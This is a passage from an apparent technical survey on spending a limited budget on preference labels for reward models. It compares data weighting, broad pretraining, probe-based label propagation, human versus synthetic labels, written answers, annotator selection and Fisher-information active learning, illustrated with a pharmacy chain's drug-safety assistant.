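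A theoretical analysis of a simplified linear model suggests why weighting can help. The model learns a false pattern from generic data with a small systematic error, and a few target labels are not enough to remove that pattern afterwards. Choosing the right generic examples prevents the model from learning it. The proof assumes the method finds the best possible subset, which the practical algorithm doesn't guarantee.

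Computing is cheap compared with expert labels. For a pool of about 77,000 comparisons, weighting needed 58 GPU-hours before it offered a better trade-off than the alternatives. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, that costs $290, about as much as 73 labels at $4 each.

### Starting from a broadly trained reward model

A developer can also leave the generic data as it is, train a reward model on all of it, and then fine-tune that model on the target set. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They then fine-tuned these models on three existing preference datasets and compared them with models that had skipped the forum stage.

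The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is without forum training and the second is with it. All scores are adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 labels (HelpSteer2) | 100,000 labels (UltraFeedback) | 800,000 labels (RLHFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between chatbots | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
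| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Well-written but flawed responses | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

Forum training helped most when few labels were available for fine-tuning. With it, 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels gave better results on all five tests than 100,000 UltraFeedback labels did without it. Label quality may explain part of this, since trained human annotators labeled HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. All three datasets are general, so the experiment shows that broad training can reduce the number of labels needed, but not how many a pharmacy would need.

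The savings are likely to be smaller where the labels record taste. As Wang and colleagues added more forum data, their models got better at spotting flawed responses, and the largest also improved on questions with correct answers, but the models did not get better at predicting subjective preferences. Differences in taste about length and formatting explain only part of this.

The topic of the forum data mattered little. A smaller model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum correctly predicted which chatbot people preferred 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for one trained on all of StackExchange and 55.1 percent for one trained on Reddit. A generic pool can be useful even when its subject differs from the application's, perhaps because careful voters reward similar qualities in many fields.

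*GRAM* (2025) gives a better idea of how many labels fine-tuning needs. The researchers fine-tuned a general reward model on either summaries or harmlessness, using between 0 and 10,000 labels from existing datasets, and concluded that 1,000 to 3,000 were enough for a high-quality reward model. Their general model was also a consistently better starting point than the others they tested. But summarising and avoiding harm are common tasks, and a general reward model is probably better at judging them than at judging answers about drug interactions.

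### Getting more from each label

Two methods from one research group have the model reason about each comparison, and both were tested on medical data. In *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025), the model reads a question with two answers and writes several judgements about which answer is better, without seeing the label. The label then shows which judgements were right. Pairing each right judgement with each wrong one produces extra training data, so two right and three wrong judgements give six pairs.

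The model then trains on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives each pair the weight

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\alpha\,|g^+-g^-|)\big)$$

A correct judgement has g⁺ = 2 if the model wrote it with high confidence and 1 otherwise. A wrong judgement has g⁻ = −2 if the model wrote it with high confidence and −1 otherwise. With α = 1, a pair of high-confidence judgements gets a weight of about 4.0, and a pair of less confident ones gets about 2.1.

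The medical data came from iCliniq, a website where people ask doctors health questions. After training on 3,000 comparisons, the model chose the preferred answer in 83.0 percent of 500 others. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same 3,000 scored 68.0 percent, and GPT-4o, which was not trained on them, scored 81.0 percent.

The two-point lead over GPT-4o amounts to ten comparisons and could easily be chance, and much stronger judge models have come out since. The 15-point lead over the ordinary reward model is more impressive, but that baseline may have been poorly trained. In the same paper's general tests, the baseline scored 46.7 percent on UltraFeedback, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

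*GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trains the policy instead of a separate judge. For each question, the model writes up to five answers with its reasoning and scores them by its own uncertainty:

$$S=-H_{\text{final}}+\lambda\,\bar H_{\text{top}}$$

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next word. The score is high when entropy is high at a few points in the reasoning but low in the final answer. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. With 3,000 comparisons from iCliniq, the trained model agreed with the medical labels 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a reward model followed by PPO and 70.1 percent for DPO.

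Neither result shows what 3,000 labels from practising doctors would achieve. The GEM paper attributes its labels to "experts or heuristic signals", so simple rules may have produced some of them, and the GFRIEND paper doesn't identify the labellers. Zhao and colleagues also used GEM's 500 test comparisons to decide how long to train, which probably makes its score too high. Rewarding confidence is also risky for a pharmacy, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong dose.

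Even these methods benefited from more labels. On general data, GEM's accuracy rose from 63.0 percent with 500 comparisons to 75.7 percent with 3,000.

A developer with fewer labels than that can turn them into written criteria for a judge model. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives a criterion from each comparison, checks that it picks the right response, and keeps the criteria that add the most to those already chosen. On HelpSteer3, a general dataset, the process stopped after 70 comparisons, or 1.5 percent of the data, because further comparisons mostly repeated the same principles. Seventy labels at $4 each would cost the pharmacy chain $280, but the method works only for preferences that someone can put into words.

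### Letting a few hundred labels label the rest

The target set can also train a cheap labeller for a much larger pool. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do this with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They take 500 labelled comparisons, record the activations h for each response, and fit a linear probe:

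$$p(h)=\sigma(v\cdot h+c)$$

The probe learns v and c so that preferred responses get high values. It then labels up to 50,000 new comparisons by choosing the response with the higher value, and the policy trains on those labels. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU.

These labels are noisy. On HH-RLHF, the probe matched the original label only 57 to 62 percent of the time, though human annotators agree with each other only about 63 percent of the time. Models that judged the same comparisons directly did no better than chance. On UltraFeedback, the largest model was right 71 percent of the time when judging directly, while the probes were right 60 to 63 percent of the time. So a probe is most useful when a judge model's choices don't match the annotators' preferences.

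Four of five models did better after DPO on 50,000 probe labels than after DPO on only 500 human labels from HH-RLHF. Both approaches used the same 500 human labels. For the largest of these four models, with 14 billion parameters, the version trained on probe labels won 47.0 percent of the judge model's comparisons and lost 28.6 percent. For another, the two versions almost tied, at 38.0 percent to 37.6 percent.

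That advantage disappeared as the number of real labels grew. Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe at 500 labels and increased the number used for direct training. By 2,500 labels, direct training performed better for all five models. A developer who can afford a few thousand labels is therefore probably better off training on them directly.

In the experiments, IPO, a variant of DPO meant to overfit less, performed best with the noisy labels. On HH-RLHF, IPO models trained on probe labels often matched or beat those trained on 50,000 original labels. But on UltraFeedback and a third dataset, Nectar, all ten IPO models trained on probe labels did worse than models trained on random labels. If random labels work better, the comparison with the original labels is weak evidence of the probe's quality.

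The method was also tried on PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, using 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24. In six of eight tests, the model trained this way gave responses closer to those the group had preferred than a model trained on all the group's labels did. The tests measured similarity of text, not whether anyone in the group liked the responses better.

A model already trained on mainstream preferences may be a poor starting point for an application whose users want something else. In PRISM, the activations for preferred and rejected responses were clearly different in models before alignment, but the difference was much smaller or absent after standard alignment.

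### How many labels should a developer buy first?

About 1,000 labels is a reasonable first purchase. This is twice the 500 at which the probe's gains began to level off, and at the low end of the 1,000 to 3,000 that *GRAM* found sufficient for fine-tuning. At $4 a label, it would cost the pharmacy chain $4,000, a fifth of its $20,000 budget, and leave enough money to change the plan.

The chain should set some of these aside for testing. With 500, an accuracy of 75 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way. With 200, the margin is about six points, too wide to detect many of the gains described above. The test must use the chain's own questions because, as Le and colleagues point out, a test on held-out generic data shows only whether a model has learned the generic preferences.

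The chain can use another 100 labels to decide when to stop training, which leaves 400 for adapting the model. It could fine-tune a good public reward model on 100, 200, then all 400 labels, and check whether test accuracy is still rising. If it is, more labels are worth buying, and most of them should be used for training. Weighting the generic pool becomes worth trying at around 1,700 labels, the smallest budget with evidence that it helps.

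If accuracy barely moves, the generic pool may contain nothing relevant. Weighting changes how much each comparison counts, but it can't add judgements that are missing from the pool. If the pool has no good examples of answers about drug interactions, the method may give more weight to comparisons that merely resemble the pharmacists' choices in length or tone. Driss and colleagues' proof that weighting can exclude badly mislabelled examples has the same limit, because it requires enough correctly labelled ones in the pool to replace them.

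In that case the chain can build its own pool by taking questions from its logs, having the policy write two answers to each, and labeling each pair with a probe or a fine-tuned reward model. If the policy's answers are all poor, a stronger model can write better ones, as in the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues on news summaries. Pharmacists would still need to check a sample. If no available model can write an answer a pharmacist would approve, the chain will have to pay a pharmacist to write one.

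## Should the budget buy human labels, model labels or written answers?

A language model can label a comparison for about a hundredth of what a person charges. For the same money, a developer could buy a few thousand human labels or several hundred thousand model labels. The developer could also pay people to write good answers for the policy to imitate.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human and model-made data at equal cost. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), which can continue text but have not yet learned to act as assistants, on two tasks: giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. For each task, they spent $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 on each kind of data, and also $13,000 on human data only. Each model first learned to imitate the winning responses and then trained on the comparisons with DPO.

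At an estimated $1.30 per human comparison, $1,000 buys 769. The same amount buys about 98,000 synthetic comparisons for helpfulness, at 1.02 cents each, or about 52,000 for summarisation, at 1.94 cents each.

To make the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the user's messages and two responses, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, chose between the responses. Writing the helpfulness data cost $15.56, while judging it cost $1,052.67 because the judge voted 32 times on every comparison. A single vote would have cut the price per comparison to about a twentieth of a cent. On average, 92 percent of the votes on a comparison agreed, so the extra votes probably changed few labels.

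### What did each budget achieve?

Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars. The win rate on helpfulness then levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo, it fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the budget reached $1,000, while the share of responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. Developers can count unfinished sentences as an early warning at almost no cost.

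With budgets of up to $1,000, human data from HelpSteer3 hardly improved the models' helpfulness. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have matched synthetic data at well below $13,000.

On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's win rate reached 59 percent with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72 percent at its best with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data even made Qwen worse:

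| Human comparisons | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41 |
| 230 | $300 | 20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53 |

The researchers suggest that a small dataset damaged Qwen's existing ability to summarise before there was enough data to improve it. Olmo and Llama could barely summarise at the start, so there was little ability to damage.

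The source of the human data also mattered. Training on SHP, whose preferences are inferred from Reddit votes, made all three models less helpful. Anthropic's HH data gave better results than SHP but worse results than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH.

### Would the result hold for other projects?

The human price is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing at least $60,000 in labour costs by the number of examples from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even at 10 cents a label, the low end of the range that Liu and colleagues gave for Skywork-Reward-V2, 10,000 labels would cost $1,000, which is still more than the synthetic data cost. At the $4 a label that physicians received in another project, 10,000 labels would cost $40,000.

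A bigger problem is that the two kinds of data differ in who wrote the responses as well as who labelled them. The synthetic responses came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so imitating them would teach a base model to behave like an assistant even if the labels were poor. In the human-labelled data, the summarisation dataset dates from 2020 and SHP's responses are forum comments. The experiment is good evidence that model-written examples are a cheap way to turn a base model into an assistant, but weaker evidence that a model's label can replace a pharmacist's.

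The judge model may also favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic data. As a check, two of the researchers each judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. The samples were small, and neither task required expert knowledge.

The models were small, and the researchers think the quality of the synthetic data limited its results. Much stronger models can now write and label such data, which could improve those results. It is unclear whether human data would still overtake synthetic data on helpfulness.

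### Can a developer combine the two?

Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data. If a share α of the money goes on human data, the numbers of examples are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

where c is the cost of one example. Because human helpfulness data cost about 130 times as much, spending 90 percent of the money on them would still give 14 synthetic examples for every human one. The researchers therefore tested human shares from 95 to 99 percent. At 99 percent, the budget buys 9,900 human examples and about 12,700 synthetic ones.

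Mixing human and synthetic data did worse in almost every case than using the better source alone. With Llama, the mixtures won 52 to 56 percent of the summarisation comparisons, less than either source achieved separately. However, these mixtures weighted every example equally. Driss and colleagues used learned weights, and their mixture of human and model labels worked better than human labels alone, so the equal-weight mixtures may have done worse because of how the data were combined.

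Routing is another way to combine human and model labels, in which people label some comparisons and a model labels the rest. HyPER (Miranda et al., 2025) predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and model labels, and uses these predictions to choose which comparisons to send to people.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, instead estimate how wrong the model's label is likely to be. A small model gives a probability p that the user prefers the first response, and three larger models give an average probability μ. If μ is right, the expected squared error of the small model's label is

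$$s=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2$$

When the small model and the larger models both give a probability of 0.9, s is only 0.09, so a human label would add little. If the larger models give 0.3 instead, s rises to 0.57, and the comparison is a good candidate for human labeling.

Ding and colleagues wanted to represent users with different tastes, so their method also gives priority to users whose preferences the small model predicts badly and to any group the developer chooses. With true labels on 20 percent of comparisons, the trained policies predicted preferences better than policies trained only on model labels, closing 75 to 86 percent of the gap to policies trained only on true labels.

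This test used synthetic preferences, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators. The model labels also came from the small model, with only 4 billion parameters. A developer who can already consult three larger models could use their labels instead, which might leave a much smaller gap for people to close.

### How can a few human labels guide many model labels?

Under simple routing, each human label improves only the comparison it belongs to. Liu and colleagues used theirs several times over, to find a reward model's mistakes, to guide the models that labelled more data, and to check the results. They ran eight rounds of the following procedure:

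1. They trained a reward model on model-labelled comparisons and tested it on human-labelled ones.
2. For each test comparison, they retrieved similar ones from a pool of unchecked data, taking more where the reward model had been wrong or unsure.
3. A group of language models labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled comparisons in the prompt as examples.

If the reward model chose the wrong response, step 2 retrieved eight similar comparisons. If it chose the right response and gave it probability p, step 2 retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up. A correct choice at 60 percent confidence therefore led to four comparisons, and a correct choice at 90 percent led to one.

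After these rounds, the team processed tens of millions of other comparisons without further human labelling. If the reward model agreed with a comparison's existing label, the comparison could stay in the dataset unchanged. Otherwise, the language models relabelled it. The team also checked consistency with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data.

Fewer than 500,000 comparisons went through full human verification, less than 2 percent of the final 26 million. The number of human labels may have been much lower, because nine months of work at the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week would produce about 80,000 to 120,000.

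The researchers ran several versions of a single round to measure what the human work added. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the same models without those examples.

Human labels were much more useful when annotators had good instructions and tools. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good response should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which also let annotators use search engines and language models, raised it to 3.2.

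The researchers also measured how often different labelling methods agreed with their verified human labels:

| Method | Objective comparisons (percent) | Subjective comparisons (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without model tools | 81 | 76 |
| Models guided by people | 87 | 77 |
| Models guided by people, with similar examples retrieved | 93 | 84 |

This comparison favours methods that combine people and models, because the verified labels came from people who used models as aids.

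These results seem to contradict those of Banerjee and colleagues, whose models improved a great deal with no human labels, but the difference is probably due to the starting points. Banerjee and colleagues trained base models, which had almost everything to learn about being an assistant. Liu and colleagues began with a reward model that had already learned from a carefully chosen dataset, so ordinary model labels added little. A pharmacy chain that starts with a good public reward model is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation.

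Liu and colleagues also suggest spending half of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, and the other half on 500,000 model labels at 5 cents each plus several million automatic checks at 1 cent each. But the labels alone would use up the whole budget, and three million checks would cost another $30,000.

A simpler approach is to train a small model on some human labels and have it label everything else. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* does this with models of at most 0.5 billion parameters, and gives each new comparison the weight

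$$C=2\sigma(m)-1$$

where m is the margin between the two responses' scores. A tie gets no weight, a margin of 1 gets 0.46 and a margin of 3 gets 0.91, so the policy learns mostly from labels the small model is sure about.

On HH-RLHF, this method worked better than training with human labels on every comparison, even when only 20 percent of the comparisons had them. That 20 percent is about 34,000 labels, which would cost $44,000 at $1.30 each. The method would save money for a developer planning to buy well over 100,000 labels, but the experiments don't show that it would work with a few hundred. The results also come from single training runs scored by a reward model.

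### When are written answers worth more than comparisons?

A written answer shows the policy what to do, while a comparison only shows which of two existing answers is better. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide money between the two. They trained base models on written answers, then used DPO to train them on comparisons, with 100 to 20,000 examples in total. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

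Training on written answers alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with larger budgets it was better to spend most of the money on comparisons. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

The researchers calculated these figures as if both kinds of example cost the same. Their own synthetic mathematics data cost $0.0023 per written answer and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison. They also simulated cost ratios of 10 to 1, 5 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 5 on the mathematics and instruction tasks. At most of these ratios, it was still better to buy some written answers first and then spend more on comparisons. It was better to spend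 a larger share on written answers when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons.

Leaving out written answers altogether worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often replied to a problem with just a number or a short phrase, even when told to show its steps. DPO penalises the policy for moving far from its reference model, which here was the base model, and learning to write out full solutions required a large move. Weakening the penalty helped a little.

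Training on written answers first solves this problem by changing the reference model. Once that model writes solutions step by step, DPO can improve them without having to change the whole style. Spending less than 10 percent of the budget on written answers improved results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 15 to 20 percent. Reading 50 responses from each model confirmed that the model trained with DPO alone did some reasoning but had not learned the required format.

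Most developers now start from a model that already reasons step by step, so they may not have this problem, but it could return if an application needs an unfamiliar format. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants every drug warning to give the severity, the reason and the next step, in that order. A few written examples would teach this format more directly than thousands of comparisons between answers that don't follow it.

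But written answers from experts could be expensive. If a pharmacist charged $4 for a comparison and $40 for a written answer, a tenth of the chain's $20,000 budget would buy only 50 answers, compared with the 1,000 that made up a tenth of the data in the mathematics experiment. The chain could save money by having a model draft each answer and paying a pharmacist to correct it.

### When are comparisons not enough?

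An annotator comparing two answers picks one even if both are unsafe, so someone has to judge an answer directly to find out whether it is safe. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a budget between these direct judgements, which they call true labels, and cheaper comparisons.

In their setting, two AI models each guess the true value for free. The pharmacy chain might ask two models to score the safety of each answer, for example. A pharmacist can then say which guess is closer, at a cost of 1, or give the true score, at a cost of ρ. The budget B limits the number of each:

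$$\rho\,n_{\text{true}}+n_{\text{comparison}}\leq B$$

The aim is to estimate some property of all the answers, such as their average safety, as precisely as possible. Dong and colleagues prove that comparisons belong in the best mix whenever

$$\rho>\frac{e_1-e_3}{e_2-e_3}$$

The top of the fraction is the extra information from a true label, beyond what the free guesses provide, and the bottom is the extra information from a comparison. If a true label is five times as informative, comparisons are worth buying once a true label costs more than five times as much. (This version of the rule chooses at random which answers get each kind of label.)

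They also prove that comparisons can't fully replace true labels if true labels carry information that comparisons don't. For example, if both models overrate the safety of every answer, a pharmacist can pick the closer guess every time without revealing how far off it is. As the share of true labels approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, estimating how phrases such as "I think" affect the ratings. For the same budget, their mix of labels gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90 percent of the time, as intended. But they derived the comparisons from the human ratings, so the comparisons had no errors of their own. Real annotators would make some mistakes, making comparisons less valuable.

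This result is about measurement and doesn't show how to split a training budget. But reward models have a similar limitation. The Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences in score, so the comparisons can't establish which score counts as safe. If the chain wants to block every answer below a safety threshold, it will need pharmacists to set that threshold by judging some answers directly.

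### Should each comparison get one label or several?

For training data, a rough calculation favours collecting one label per comparison. As calculated earlier, a label from an annotator who is right about 72 percent of the time carries 0.15 bits, so labels on three different comparisons carry 0.45 bits in total. Three independent labels on the same comparison carry 0.37 bits, or 0.30 if the developer keeps only the majority vote. New comparisons also cover more prompts, which the calculation ignores.

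A related experiment on search engines supports the same conclusion. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of labels marking which passages answer a search query. Labelling one passage for every query gave better rankings than labelling two, three or four passages for fewer queries. The extra labels were on different passages, though, so the experiment didn't test asking several people the same question.

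*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) gives a reason to put more work into each comparison when human labels are scarce. The annotator picks the best of N responses instead of the better of two, which produces a better example of a winning response. The paper puts the work at log₂N pairwise choices, or three for eight candidates, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The annotator would have to make seven choices, so a developer should compare the result with what seven ordinary labels would achieve. When a model does the labelling, the paper recommends a smaller N and more comparisons.

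Repeated labels are still useful for test data. One wrong training label among thousands does little damage, but errors in a test set of 200 comparisons can hide a real improvement. Repeated labels are also the simplest way to find out which annotators are reliable.

### Who should label which comparison?

Someone who is good at judging answers about skin creams may be poor at judging drug interactions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore let the reliability parameter β vary by topic as well as by annotator. The information that one label gives about the margin is

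$$I=\beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

where p = σ(β × margin), as before.

The table compares a reliable annotator with a less reliable one.

| Margin | Information when β = 2 | Information when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When the two responses are equally good, the reliable annotator's label is worth 16 times as much as the other annotator's. When the margin between the responses is 1, it is worth about seven times as much. If pharmacists cost about three times as much as general annotators ($4 a label compared with $1.30), they are the better buy in both cases.

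At a margin of 2, the reliable annotator's label is less than one and a half times as informative as the cheaper, less reliable annotator's, so the cheaper annotator is better value. At a margin of 3, the less reliable annotator's label is more informative. The reliable one almost always picks the better response, which shows that the margin is large but gives little information about how large. The pharmacy chain should therefore save its pharmacists for close decisions and send obvious ones to cheaper annotators, using a reward model to estimate which decisions are close.

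*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that label accuracy depends on β²σ² if response scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ². As this product rises from 2 to 10, accuracy rises from 73 to 84 percent. Better annotators (higher β) and more varied responses (higher σ²) can therefore both improve accuracy. But accurate labels aren't always informative, as the bottom row of the table shows.

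Liu, Shi and Sun look for the combination of comparison and annotator that most reduces uncertainty in the reward model. They prove that, with enough data, choosing both this way gives more precise estimates than choosing only one of the two or choosing at random. They also report better reward models in experiments on Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback and PRISM. PRISM records who made each choice, so they could estimate real annotators' reliability.

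Their budget is a number of labels rather than a sum of money, so a developer would need to divide each label's value by its price. The theory also assumes that every annotator's reliability is already known. To estimate reliability, the pharmacy chain could have all its annotators label the same small set of comparisons on each topic, then check their choices against answers that several pharmacists agreed on.

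An annotator can also seem unreliable because their taste differs from the others'. The model assumes that everyone is trying to apply the same scores, so an annotator who consistently prefers shorter answers will look careless. Giving that annotator fewer comparisons makes sense for questions about drug safety, but doing so for questions about tone could remove people who resemble the chain's customers.

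## What makes one comparison more informative than another?

When a developer chooses among thousands of comparisons, a label on one of them matters mostly for what it teaches the reward model about the others. The standard theory works this out for a simple reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of known features:

$$r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describe the response, and θ is the list of weights the reward model has to learn. Suppose the pharmacy chain describes each answer by two features, how fully it warns of risks and how friendly it sounds. Weights of (2, 1) would mean that a point of warning counts twice as much as a point of friendliness. With a language model, the features are usually the thousands of numbers it computes just before its final output.

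If z is the difference between the two responses' features, the margin is θ·z, and under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator prefers the first response with probability p = σ(θ·z).

### How much can one label reveal?

A label reveals a lot about the weights if a small change in them would noticeably change its probability. Differentiating p gives this sensitivity, p(1−p)z. The label is also noisy, with a variance of p(1−p). Fisher information multiplies the sensitivity by itself and divides by the noise:

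$$F=\frac{[p(1-p)z]\,[p(1-p)z]^{\top}}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$$

The outer product zzᵀ is a d-by-d matrix that shows which weights the label gives information about. If two answers differ only in their warnings, then z = (1, 0), and the label gives no information about the friendliness weight.

The factor p(1−p), which also appeared in the formula for comparing annotators, falls as the outcome becomes more predictable:

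| Chance of preferring the first response | Margin | p(1−p) | Labels needed to match one label on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 25 |

Ties are the most informative comparisons, even though their labels are the noisiest. The preference probability is most sensitive to the margin at a tie, and this more than makes up for the noise. Raising the margin by 0.1 moves the probability by 2.5 percentage points at a tie, but by only a tenth of a point at p = 0.99.

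The size of z matters too, because doubling it quadruples zzᵀ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore look for comparisons whose responses have very different features but whose outcome is uncertain. These two aims can conflict. Suppose two answers differ only in their warnings, and the true weight on warnings is 1. A difference of size m then gives a margin of m and information of m²p(1−p). This is 0.20 at m = 1, 0.44 at m = 2.4 and 0.28 at m = 4, so the most informative comparison is one where about 92% of annotators prefer the same answer. The theory therefore doesn't always favour near ties, and not all experiments do either.

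A comparison can have both a large z and a close decision when some differences favor one answer and some favor the other. An example is comparing a blunt answer full of warnings with a friendly one that has few. The label then shows how the weights on friendliness and warnings compare, but not how large they are.

### When would more labels settle the matter?

Fisher information measures how much a label could reveal, without accounting for what the developer already knows. Suppose customers are evenly split on whether answers should open with a greeting. The factor p(1−p) stays at its maximum of 0.25 even after several hundred labels, when the developer already knows that opinion is split. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then label noise rather than epistemic uncertainty, so more labels would add little.

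Expected information gain separates the two. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write it as a difference between two entropies:

$$\text{gain}=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big],\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average covers all the reward models that fit the data so far, weighted by credibility. The first term is the uncertainty in their combined prediction, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which model was right. The table shows the calculation for two equally credible models.

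| First model's prediction | Second model's prediction | Average | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

When both models predict 0.5, the label is equally likely under both, so it can't favour either. When they predict 0.1 and 0.9, a single label raises the probability that one model is right from 50 to 90 percent. The developer's uncertainty about which model is right falls from one bit to 0.47, so the label provides 0.53 bits of information.

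A rule that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish between the first two rows. Houlsby and colleagues warn that such rules can keep selecting cases where the labels are just noisy. Counting votes can also select comparisons that provide little information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes the most common rule for neural networks, which is to train several models and pick the comparison on which their predicted winners vary most. Two models that predict 0.49 and 0.51 disagree completely about the winner, but the label would provide only about 0.0003 bits.

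The first row of the table also seems to contradict the Fisher calculation, which rates a comparison with p = 0.5 as highly as possible. An approximation from Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, resolves this. For a single comparison it reduces to

$$\text{gain}\approx\tfrac12\log_2\big(1+p(1-p)\,v\big)$$

where v is the variance of the margin across the credible models. The Fisher factor says how sharply a label can measure the margin, and v says how much there is left to learn about it. If both models predict 0.5, they agree that the margin is 0, so v = 0 and the gain is 0. If they predict 0.1 and 0.9, the margins are −2.2 and 2.2, v is about 4.8, and the formula gives 0.57 bits, close to the exact 0.53.

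In the greeting example, if v starts at 1, the first label provides about 0.16 bits of information. After 100 labels on the same comparison, v has fallen to 0.04 and the next label provides 0.007 bits, even though customers are as divided as before.

This approximation treats the developer's uncertainty as a bell curve. Kirsch and Gal caution that this can be badly wrong when there is little data, which is when a developer most needs to choose labels well.

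### How should a developer choose a whole set of comparisons?

Fisher information adds up across comparisons:

$$M=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^{\top}$$

With enough labels, the inverse of M approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights, and the variance of the predicted margin for any comparison is zᵀM⁻¹z. Statisticians have several ways to turn M into a goal. D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights by making the determinant of M as large as possible:

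$$\max\ \det M$$

G-optimal design shrinks the largest uncertainty in any prediction:

$$\min\ \max_{z}\ z^{\top}M^{-1}z$$

Suppose the pharmacy chain can afford 100 labels, all on close decisions. In some comparisons, the two responses differ only in warnings, with z = (1, 0), and in the others they differ only in friendliness, with z = (0, 1).

| Labels on warnings | Labels on friendliness | Determinant of M | Variance for warnings | Variance for friendliness |
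|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 56 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 50 | 156 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

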